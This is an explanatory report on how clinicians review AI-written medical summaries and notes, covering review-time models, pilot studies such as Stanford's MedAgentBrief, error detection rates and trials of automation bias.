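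A clinician writing a rubric decides what a good note would contain, but doesn't check a finished note statement by statement or correct it. Shah and colleagues scored ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, so each rubric was used for 70 notes and took less than half a minute of clinician time per note. Reusing rubrics in this way shows whether a new version of a tool is better than the last, and takes little clinician time. It doesn't help with a summary for a new patient, because somebody would have to write a new rubric first.

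An LLM can also write the rubrics, for about $0.02 each. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the LLM's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rankings of the notes less well than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. For the last three versions, the two levels of agreement were about equal, partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. By that stage most notes scored near the maximum, which made them hard to rank. Canvas Medical funded the study and was testing its own product, so it would be useful to see the result repeated elsewhere.

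### Why the times differ so much

| Study | Task | Source for each item | Reviewers | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst and Mendel | Label errors in a summary of about 500 words | Detailed medical notes | Well-trained clinicians | Mean 92 min |
| Hegselmann and colleagues, doctor-written summaries | Mark and classify hallucinations | Up to about 730 words | Two senior medical students | Mean 18 min, plus 4 min of discussion |
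| Hegselmann and colleagues, LLM-written summaries | Mark and classify hallucinations | Up to about 730 words, shared by five summaries | The same two students | Mean 12 min, plus 2 min of discussion |
| *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* | Rate nine qualities | Median 2,971 words | Seven physicians | Median 10.93 min (junior) or 9.82 min (senior) |
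| Shah and colleagues | Write a rubric | Transcript (median 419 words) and patient background | Twenty clinicians | Mean 17.7 min per accepted rubric |

The longest time for a full check is about nine times the shortest. Source length must explain some of the difference, but the check's level of detail seems to matter more. Physicians using the PDSQI-9 covered about 270 words of source text a minute. The annotators marking doctor-written summaries covered at most about 40, because they had to find evidence for each statement and classify any statement without it.

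Reviews also take longer when there are more errors, since reviewers have to describe each one. The UMass Amherst and Mendel summaries had nearly eight errors each, compared with about three hallucinations in the doctor-written summaries and one in the LLM-written summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues studied. Comparing a mean with a median also exaggerates the gap in review times a little, because a few very long reviews can raise a mean, such as the 92 minutes, but hardly affect a median.

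Knowing the patient probably saves time. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators were a third faster with the LLM-written summaries, which the researchers attribute to the 100 summaries covering only 20 patients. After the first summary for a patient, an annotator already knew the source. These summaries also had fewer hallucinations to label, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. A clinician who treated the patient starts out knowing even more, but may fill gaps in the summary from memory.

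None of these times includes correcting the text. Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the hallucinations in the doctor-written summaries as a separate job after the labelling. The times are also a poor guide to how long it takes to search for omissions, because physicians using the PDSQI-9 gave one score for thoroughness and didn't have to list what was missing. The figures don't apply to draft review either, for which clinicians usually have much less time.

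### A simple time model

A rough formula can show how these factors combine:

*T* = *S*/*r* + *n*·*l* + *e*·*f*

*T* is the total time in minutes. The first term is the time to read the source record, where *S* is its length in words and *r* is the reading speed in words per minute. The second is the time to check the summary's statements, where *n* is the number of statements and *l* is the average time to look one up. The third is the time to correct the errors, where *e* is the number of errors and *f* is the average time to fix one.

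Suppose a reviewer reads a 5,000-word record at 250 words a minute, which takes 20 minutes. The summary contains 30 statements, and looking up each one takes 20 seconds, or 10 minutes in all. The reviewer finds three errors and spends a minute fixing each. The full check takes 33 minutes, about 60% of it spent reading the record.

These inputs are only illustrative, and 20 seconds per look-up may be optimistic. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators could have read even their longest sources in about three minutes, but they spent 18 minutes on each doctor-written summary. If a typical summary had 15 statements and each of its three or so hallucinations took a minute to label, that leaves nearly 50 seconds to look up each statement. At 50 seconds per look-up, the 33-minute check would take 48 minutes.

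Some look-ups also take much longer than others. A reviewer can confirm a correct drug dose as soon as they find it in the record, but to confirm a hallucination they have to keep searching until they are satisfied that no note supports the statement.

The UMass Amherst and Mendel clinicians' time of 92 minutes is plausible for a longer record and summary. For example, reading 10,000 words of notes, checking 50 statements at 50 seconds each and spending a minute on each of eight errors would take about 90 minutes. The clinicians may have worked under quite different conditions, but a reviewer wouldn't have to be unusually slow to take that long.

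The formula covers one reviewer. A second would double the staff time, and the two would then need to discuss their differences. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators spent a fifth as long on discussion as on labelling. At that rate, the 33-minute check would take about 79 minutes of staff time.

For very long records, reading time makes a full check impractical. The PDSQI-9 paper cites a study in which one in five patients arrived at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick* (206,000 words). Reading one at 250 words a minute would take nearly 14 hours. The reviewer would have to search the chart or read selected notes instead, which raises the risk of not noticing something the summary left out.

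### Which part of the work a tool can shorten

Different tools reduce different terms in the formula. A source link, which takes the reviewer from a statement to the passage it came from, reduces the look-up time *l*. An automated fact-checker reduces *n* if the reviewer looks up only the statements it flags. A tool that flags possible omissions can reduce the number of words the reviewer reads, *S*, and suggested corrections can reduce the fixing time *f*. The table applies invented savings to the 33-minute example.

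| Tool and assumed effect | Reading (min) | Look-ups (min) | Corrections (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20 | 10 | 3 | 33 |
| Source links cut each look-up to 5 seconds | 20 | 2.5 | 3 | 25.5 |
| A fact-checker leaves 6 of 30 statements to look up | 20 | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Omission flags cut reading to 1,000 words | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| Suggested corrections halve the fixing time | 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
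| All four | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Source links and fact-checkers can't bring the total below 23 minutes in this example because the reviewer still has to read the record and correct the errors. Omission flags save the most time here, but that depends on the inputs. If each look-up takes 50 seconds, a fact-checker that eliminates 24 look-ups saves 20 minutes, compared with 16 for omission flags.

A more accurate summariser would save little time. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, the number of hallucinations in a small Llama model's test summaries fell from 29 to 15 after researchers used an automated detector to train it. Halving the three errors in the example would save only 90 seconds, because the reviewer would still have to do the full check to know that there were fewer errors.

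The six-minute review is no longer a full check, because the fact-checker and omission flags save time by letting the reviewer skip 24 of the 30 statements and four-fifths of the record. Any error that those two tools miss in the skipped material is likely to stay in the summary. Source links and suggested corrections, by contrast, speed up steps that the reviewer still carries out.

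## Reviewing AI drafts in daily clinical work

The clinician who signs an AI-written draft usually reviews it in a few minutes between patients. Hospitals adopt these tools partly to save clinicians time, so reviewing a draft has to take less time than writing the document.

### The break-even condition

A draft saves time only if checking and correcting it take less time than writing the document from scratch. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) proposed that note-writing software should pass this test before doctors adopt it. Three doctors took part in their small early trial with mock consultations, and in 14 of 16 timed edits, the doctor edited the machine-written note faster than they had written their own.

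A draft saves time if *C* + *A* < *W*, where *C* is the time to check the draft, *A* the time to amend it and *W* the time to write the document without one. This assumes that the clinician uses every draft. A clinician who reads a draft, rejects it and writes their own version takes *C* + *W*. If they use a share *u* of the drafts, the average time per document is *C* + *uA* + (1 − *u*)*W*, so drafts save time overall only if *C*/*u* + *A* < *W*.

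Suppose a document takes 10 minutes to write, and a draft takes three minutes to check and two to correct. Each draft the clinician uses saves five minutes. If they use only 57% of drafts, as physicians did in a Stanford pilot, the average saving falls to about a minute and a half, because they spend three minutes checking each draft they reject. They lose less time if they can tell at a glance that a draft is unusable.

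A full check can easily take longer than writing the summary. The check in the earlier time model took 33 minutes, while April Liang, a hospital doctor quoted in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, estimates that she needs 15 to 30 minutes to write a discharge summary. To save time, a clinician must either already know much of the record or leave some of it unchecked.

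### Why the treating clinician is faster

Moramarco and colleagues thought that editing would save more time on consultation notes than on other kinds of summary. The doctor who edits a consultation note has just spoken to the patient, whereas an outside editor has to read the whole source first.

The same applies to a hospital doctor who has looked after the patient all week. This doctor could skip most of the 20 minutes that the reviewer in the 33-minute example spent reading the record. If they also recognised 24 of the 30 statements as correct, they would need one minute to read the draft, two to look up the other six statements and three to correct the errors, or about six minutes in total.

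The treating doctor also needs to ask fewer questions about information missing from the notes. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Goldsmith (2026) reports that resident physicians took about 10 minutes to evaluate each AI-written summary. They had to ask the treating team for information missing from the notes for 9 of 37 summaries during development and 3 of 9 in the final test. Goldsmith also cites a study in which up to 11% of the information in discharge summaries came from the clinician's memory.

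However, the six-minute review is incomplete. The doctor accepts 24 statements because the statements match the doctor's own memory, and looks for omissions only by recalling what else happened. This works well for the main diagnosis, but less well for a dose that a colleague changed overnight or a test result that arrived on the doctor's day off.

Hospital doctors also hand patients over to each other, so the one who signs the summary may have known the patient for only a day. Liang found the AI drafts especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which wasn't central to the stay but was important for the primary care team to know. Drafts for these complex patients would also be the hardest for her to check from memory, so the doctor has to either spend time reading the notes or trust the draft.

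### Draft review on a Stanford ward

Stanford researchers tested the review of AI drafts in routine care using MedAgentBrief, a tool they had built, and published the results in May 2026. Eleven hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital care) used it for 10 weeks from August to October 2025 on a 24-bed unit in Redwood City, California.

Every night the tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise each patient's stay so far. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the model wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest note, then revised it using the notes in date order, cross-checked it and added citations. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes the developers' earlier evaluation of this process with MedFactEval, their automated test of whether a summary contains key facts. The physicians received the drafts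 by secure email each morning and could use, edit or ignore them.

The tool wrote 1,274 drafts for patients who accounted for 384 discharges. Physicians used AI text in 219 (57%) of the final discharge summaries. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in a quarter of them, more than any other type of error.

Some of the omissions were unavoidable. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the missing items were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. In other cases the model had the information but didn't treat it as important. A physician reviewing a draft in the morning therefore has to add the day's events even if everything in the draft is correct.

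The physicians rated how much harm each draft could have done if left unedited. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 drafts and potential for mild harm in 11, including nine where they thought harm was unlikely. (Stanford University's news story gives 21 for mild harm, but the ratings would then total 110.) They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It described the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later decided that this draft posed no risk.

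These ratings probably make the drafts look better than they were. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and they may have rejected some drafts because of errors. Physicians also reported only the errors they noticed, so the number they missed is unknown.

### Time saved, felt and measured

More than 65% of the physicians in the pilot thought the drafts saved them time. Nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget, while Stanford University reports a perceived saving of more than 10 minutes. The time saved was much smaller when measured from the EHR's activity logs.

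Seven physicians had log data from before the pilot for comparison. The median time per discharge summary fell for five of them and rose by up to 1.5 minutes for the other two. The largest reduction, 2.9 minutes (from 10.7 to 7.8), was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.13). Six of the seven showed no significant change in how soon after discharge they finished their summaries, and the other took 4.3 days longer.

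TechTarget describes 2.9 minutes as the average saving, but Stanford University correctly describes three minutes as the best case. Even if all five faster physicians had saved the full 2.9 minutes, the two slower ones would have brought the average below 1.9 minutes.

The researchers attribute the gap to revising a draft feeling like less effort than writing one. How time was measured may also have contributed. The logs recorded time spent in the discharge summary, which probably left out time spent searching the notes beforehand. If a draft made some of that searching unnecessary, the time saved would not appear in the logs. On the other hand, the logs wouldn't include time spent reading the draft in an email. To measure the real saving, a hospital would need to time the whole task, from opening the chart to signing the summary.

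A study of pre-visit summaries at NYU Langone Health in New York also found a small change. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, gave Epic's note summariser to 22 volunteer outpatient clinicians. The clinicians had no document to sign, so the tool would save time if reading and checking the summary was quicker than reading the notes.

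For the 17 clinicians with complete data, average chart review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit in the three months before the launch to 3 minutes 4 seconds in the three months after the launch month. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.22), and six of the 17 became slower. Each clinician counts equally in these averages. Weighting by visits reduces the saving from 18 seconds to roughly 10, because the quicker reviewers saw about three-quarters of the patients.

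Nearly all the improvement came from six clinicians who had spent more than 3.4 minutes per visit before the launch. Their average fell from 5 minutes 58 seconds to 5 minutes 9 seconds, while the other 11 saved one second on average. Silberlust and colleagues suggest giving the tool to slower reviewers first. But some of the six may have had an unusually slow few months before the launch, perhaps with more complicated patients, and would have sped up anyway. The study had no control group that could reveal this effect, known as regression to the mean.

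The logs also didn't include the time clinicians spent waiting for a summary to appear. Clinicians complained that the summary took too long for about 10% of the 444 summaries that received feedback. Some of the time saved may have come from reading less, since five of the 22 clinicians said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking a blood thinner, and a clinician who had skipped the notes could easily have believed it.

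Notes from AI scribes should be easier to review than either tool's summaries, but the time savings are still modest. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of five US hospitals over more than two years, in which scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, a 10% reduction. In *Pilot Study of Artificial Intelligence AI Scribes on Hospitalists Time Allocation*, observers timed hospitalists at four hospitals and found a 2.3-minute reduction in documentation time, which was not statistically significant.

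### A test where physicians wrote the notes first

A South Korean experiment found a much larger proportional saving. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues) reports that the median time to complete a discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0 seconds when emergency physicians edited an AI draft. The drafts came from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that the researchers had trained further on medical text and on cases from their own hospital in Seoul.

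The order of the tasks makes this result hard to interpret. Six physicians wrote notes by hand for 50 past patients, took a one-hour break, and then edited AI drafts for the same 50 patients. The researchers randomised the order of the patients in the second session, but every physician wrote by hand first. By the second session, the physicians had already read about each patient, decided what to include, and practised using the test system on 50 notes, so they would probably have been faster even without a draft.

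In practice, emergency physicians know their patients equally well whether they edit a draft or write by hand. A fairer experiment would have each physician write by hand for half the patients and edit drafts for the other half, with different halves assigned to different physicians. Moramarco and colleagues used the same order as the Seoul team and pointed out that it could bias the times in either direction. Having just written a note might speed up the editing, or it might make the doctor less willing to accept a draft in another style.

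Some of the time saving in Seoul is probably real, because the physicians kept most of the drafts' wording and so had less to type. On a measure of text overlap where 1 means identical, their edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the notes they had written themselves.

The notes were also much shorter than a typical discharge summary. One example in the paper is 56 words long in English, which takes about 13 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A physician who took the median time would have about 19 seconds left to check such a note against the record and edit it. The department sees about 60,000 patients a year, and emergency physicians discharge roughly 70% of them. If each note really took 35 seconds less, the physicians would together save about 410 hours a year, or just over an hour a day.

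Three other physicians rated the notes without knowing how they were written. They scored the edited notes higher than the handwritten ones for correctness, completeness, conciseness and clinical usefulness. But they rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). Editing helped mainly by making the notes more concise. The differences in correctness are too small to mean much, especially as the raters often disagreed about correctness. The gap was also not significant when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case.

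PHI Digital Healthcare, which helped fund the study, supplied the drafts and recorded the times. Its staff took no part in the ratings or the analysis.

### How much of a draft clinicians change

The amount of editing is easier to measure than the time spent checking, because software can compare the draft with the final text. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used this approach at NYU Langone in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They compared an Epic tool's summaries of 100 hospital stays, each lasting four to eight days, with those written by the patients' own clinicians.

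Ten resident physicians edited the AI and clinician versions without knowing which was which. The researchers gave them 10 minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each version, to imitate the pressure of a working day. The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text on average, compared with 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Senior physicians rated the two edited versions about equal overall. They found the AI versions more complete but with slightly more false content remaining.

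Each percentage is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. It measures how much the wording changed, but not how important the changes were. In the earlier worked example, correcting the apixaban dose from 2.5 mg to 5 mg means deleting two characters, while removing a harmless but wordy sentence could mean deleting a hundred. A low percentage can mean the draft was good or the reviewer didn't look closely.

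The study doesn't show whether the AI drafts saved time, because the researchers fixed the editing time in advance. The residents also edited an existing text in both cases rather than writing one from scratch. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the study, points out that the 10-minute limit and the unfamiliar patients may have made subtle errors harder to detect. A treating doctor would know more about the patient at the start, but might not have 13 uninterrupted minutes.

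The tool has also changed since then. Like the San Diego summariser, it ran on early models that could handle only a little text at a time, so it had to summarise summaries and often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround, and NYU has worked with Epic to add citations to the notes so physicians can check facts faster.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a 2026 study in which the university's researchers asked doctors whether they would sign discharge summaries. The study covered 1,294 hospital stays. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote about half the summaries, and the rest were the clinicians' originals. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

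Those minor changes can take a few seconds and still be essential to the patient's safety. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information in the clinical section, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. The doctors declined to approve only about 8% of the AI summaries, so at least about 18% must have received both an approval and a harm score of 3 or more.

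The Imperial result is good evidence that AI drafts can be at least as acceptable as the summaries doctors currently write. But the doctors assessed past cases, and approving a summary in a study is different from signing it on a ward. The stays were short, with a median of three days according to Yesil. The comparison also doesn't show how long the edits would take.

AI drafts can increase editing work. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-written reports on medical images. In one study of brain MRI, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. However, having the AI draft the impression (the report's conclusions) increased both editing time and the amount of text changed.

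The MRI finding is weak evidence about summaries of patients' notes because it comes from a single study, and radiologists check reports against images rather than notes. Huang and colleagues judged none of the 101 studies to have a low risk of bias, and found too few comparable results to combine. Still, the MRI example is a good reason to measure reading and editing time together, since a tool can speed up one and slow down the other.

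### Whether drafts reduce mental effort

In a passage quoted by TechTarget, the Stanford researchers concluded that their tool's main benefit was "cognitive offloading rather than clock-time efficiency". They argue that a draft gives the physician a structured starting point, which makes the work less tiring even if it takes almost as long.

Their best evidence is that burnout fell. Ten of the 11 physicians completed a questionnaire on work exhaustion before and after the pilot. Their average score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 (*P* = 0.03) on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores mean more burnout. The average started above 1.33, the usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout, and finished below it. Two of the ten physicians had higher scores after the pilot.

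The same physicians completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task is. If the drafts reduced burnout by making the work easier, this score should have fallen too. The score fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, but the change was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.3), and three of the ten physicians had higher scores than before. With so few people, a real improvement could easily have failed to reach significance, but the result gives the researchers' explanation little support.

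Without a control group, it is also unclear whether the tool caused the fall in burnout. Exhaustion depends on staffing, patient numbers and recent holidays, all of which can change in 10 weeks. The physicians knew they were testing a tool meant to help them, which may have affected their answers. The burnout score was also one of several secondary outcomes, so it was more likely that at least one would improve by chance.

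One doctor in the study by Moramarco and colleagues worried that editing a note might be quicker than writing it but need more concentration, because the doctor has to read every statement critically. There is little research on how mentally demanding this work is with LLMs. A table of studies in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, lists only one on an LLM-based tool. Results for other clinical software were mixed. In one simulation, a decision-support tool roughly halved paediatricians' scores for mental demand, but in a children's emergency department, workload scores rose from 43 to 57 with an AI tool that warns of sepsis.

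The physicians' behaviour is some evidence in the tool's favour. They could have ignored the drafts, but they used them for more than half of discharges. MedAgentBrief also stayed in use for six months after the pilot, until Stanford turned it off to make way for a similar product from its EHR supplier. People don't usually keep using something that makes their work harder, though they might keep using a draft because it lets them check less. UCLA's randomised trial of a chart summariser should be a fairer test because it has a control group.

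According to epocrates, the Stanford researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients. A manager who relied on the physicians' own estimates might expect each summary to take 10 minutes less, but the logged saving averaged less than two minutes. If that manager assigned more patients to fill the expected time, physicians would have to save time elsewhere. They could easily spend less time checking drafts, because a signed summary doesn't show how thoroughly it was checked.

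## The errors that reviewers miss

A clinician's signature shows that they accepted a summary, but not how closely they checked it. The number of edits is also an imperfect measure, because clinicians edit for many reasons besides correcting errors.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer patients' questions about cataract surgery. For some questions the surgeons edited a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o themselves, and for others they told the model what to change. The researchers classified 142 edits by purpose. Only 27 corrected something wrong or ambiguous, while 63 cut unnecessary detail, 43 added missing or local information and nine improved the wording.

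A clinician can also edit a draft and leave its error in place. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained a factual error or a harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, for each flawed draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, which is about seven to nine physicians per draft. So at least four physicians per flawed draft edited the text without fixing the error.

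### The surviving-error formula

The number of errors left after a review is *E* × (1 − *d*), where *E* is the number of errors in the draft and *d* is the detection rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. The formula assumes the reviewer corrects every error they find and doesn't add any. The second assumption doesn't always hold. In the Seoul experiment, the physicians' edits made the drafts slightly less complete.

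A better model reduces *E*, but the benefit can disappear if reviewers become less careful. Suppose a hospital's summariser makes 100 errors a week and clinicians find 80% of them, so they miss 20. If the hospital then buys a model that makes 50 errors a week, but clinicians trust it more and find only half of them, they miss 25.

The number of errors that clinicians report is a different quantity, *E* × *d*. Twenty reported errors could mean that the drafts contained 25 errors at a detection rate of 80%, or 100 at a rate of 20%. A low number of reports can therefore mean good drafts or poor checking, so the error reports from Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot can't show how many errors reached the final summaries.

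To measure *d*, researchers need their own count of the errors, which depends heavily on what they accept as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, producing 565 notes. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to search the notes for possible errors, then had Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 try to refute each one, with a third model deciding when the two disagreed. They instructed the models to reject a possible error whenever they could defend doing so.

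Under this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts, and they agreed with the models on 32 of 33 confirmed errors. But one of them also judged nine possible errors that the models had rejected, and thought all nine were genuine.

The researchers then reviewed a fifth of the notes again with a more lenient instruction. The share of possible errors they judged acceptable rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A detection rate therefore also needs a clear definition of an error, because a reviewer who ignores trivial mistakes will seem careless if those mistakes are counted as errors.

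Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors or thought many weren't worth counting.

### What doctors caught in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on the preprint site medRxiv in October 2026, reports a trial that counted errors before and after doctors' review in routine care. The researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. A downloadable LLM running on the hospital's own computers drafted the discharge documents for one group, while the other group's came from the usual templates. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 with AI drafts and 59 without.

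Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) before signing them, but that figure alone probably makes their checking look more thorough than it was. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions, or hallucinations, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The wrong expansions count as inaccuracies because the correct information was in the record in shorthand.

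| Type of error | In the drafts (*E*) | Corrected | Detection rate (*d*) | Surviving, *E* × (1 − *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% | 4 |
| Wrong abbreviation expansions | 22 | 6 | 27% | 16 |

With so few errors, both rates are uncertain. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 61–93% for the additions and 13–48% for the abbreviations. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is probably not due to chance. The overall detection rate of 55% is not very useful because it depends on the mix of errors. The same doctors would miss a much larger share of the errors from a model that rarely added anything but often misread abbreviations.

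The errors left after review do not seem to have been dangerous, since the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, and finding no serious errors in 58 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would matter in a busy department. The trial also didn't measure the children's health after discharge.

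The AI drafts made no difference to how well families understood their discharge information, which was the trial's main outcome (gap between groups −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). Nearly a quarter of the randomised children were missing from the analysis, which could have affected this comparison. The missing data matter less for the detection rates, which come from comparing drafts with final documents.

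A wrong expansion that is harmless when it is made can still be copied into the child's later summaries. Liu and colleagues tested one round of this copying and suggest simulating several to see whether errors accumulate.

### Detection rates in simulations

Doctors did much worse at finding hallucinations in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians who reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and about 13% of the clinicians found none.

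The doctors in the paediatric trial removed unsupported additions at about five times that rate. One likely reason is that they had just seen the child. The two groups also differed in experience and in the text they reviewed, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from having just seen the patient.

The junior clinicians were no better at catching the more serious errors. A hospital might accept a low detection rate if clinicians missed mostly trivial errors, but this result suggests they may miss dangerous ones too. The absence of serious errors in the paediatric trial doesn't contradict this, because the doctors there may have caught them or the model may not have made any.

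More experienced doctors also miss many errors. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 20 practising physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four flawed AI-drafted replies, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

### Testing for automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A low detection rate does not prove it, because people also miss errors in text written by other people. To test for it, researchers need to compare what clinicians do with and without faulty machine output.

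*NEJM AI* published a randomised trial of this kind in April 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the original recommendations, and the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

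The physicians given the faulty recommendations chose the right diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the control group. They also scored lower on diagnostic reasoning, 73.3% against 84.9%, a measure that included the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The averages include three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice were correct about 62% of the time on the other three. Many of them must therefore have noticed the problem with the advice, ignored it or never looked at it.

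The trial had no group working without AI, so the difference may be partly due to correct recommendations helping the control group. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) included such a group in their trial with 111 medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones didn't significantly improve it. This makes it more likely that bad advice itself does harm, although novices may be easier to mislead than qualified physicians.

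Both trials tested advice about a diagnosis, not summaries of a record. A physician can judge a proposed diagnosis using general medical knowledge and the case in front of them. That knowledge helps less when a summary gives a plausible but incorrect dose, because only the record or the treating team can show what the patient was supposed to receive. We can't tell from the *NEJM AI* result whether clinicians would be worse at checking summaries for this reason, or better if they know the patient well.

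### Why errors get past reviewers

Researchers have studied how often clinicians miss errors much more thoroughly than why they miss them. Most explanations are inferences from the types of error they miss and from what clinicians say about their own work.

Reviewers may miss errors partly because LLM text is fluent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that this text is often indistinguishable from an expert's, which removes a useful warning sign. Older software gave more of these signs. For example, when a speech-recognition system mishears a drug name, the sentence may make no sense, so the reader stops to fix it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a much larger improvement than the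 recent studies of LLM drafts would suggest, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and definitions of an error differ.

In the NYU Langone study by Small and colleagues, residents edited the AI summaries less than the others, and the edited AI summaries contained slightly more false content. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small warns that AI can convince clinicians that its text is correct. But the residents didn't know which summaries came from the AI, so unless they guessed, trust in machines can't explain why they edited those summaries less. They may have done so because the text was polished. The AI drafts may also have needed fewer changes of style and had more errors to begin with.

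Plausible detail can hide an error even from an attentive reader. When a model expands an ambiguous abbreviation, for example, the ambiguity is no longer visible. If a doctor writes "CP" for cerebral palsy and the model writes "chest pain", the result looks like an ordinary part of a medical history. The reader has no reason to check it unless they remember the patient or notice that the phrase doesn't fit. This could explain why the paediatric doctors caught so few of these errors, although the trial's counts don't show what the doctors were thinking.

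Fox and colleagues found similar errors in scribe notes. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. The patient may have described the rash, but a later reader would assume that a clinician had seen it. In another consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it. The researchers audited unsigned notes, so the clinicians might have caught these errors before signing.

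Clinicians who are short of time have a reason to leave a draft unchanged. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they had a draft to edit directly. But they edited only 24% of the drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, almost as long as writing from scratch. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts they accepted unchanged, which must have taken them about 21 seconds each. The drafts were roughly 60 words long, so reading one at 250 words a minute would take 14 of those seconds.

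None of these studies varied the time available to see how much it mattered. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with faulty advice.

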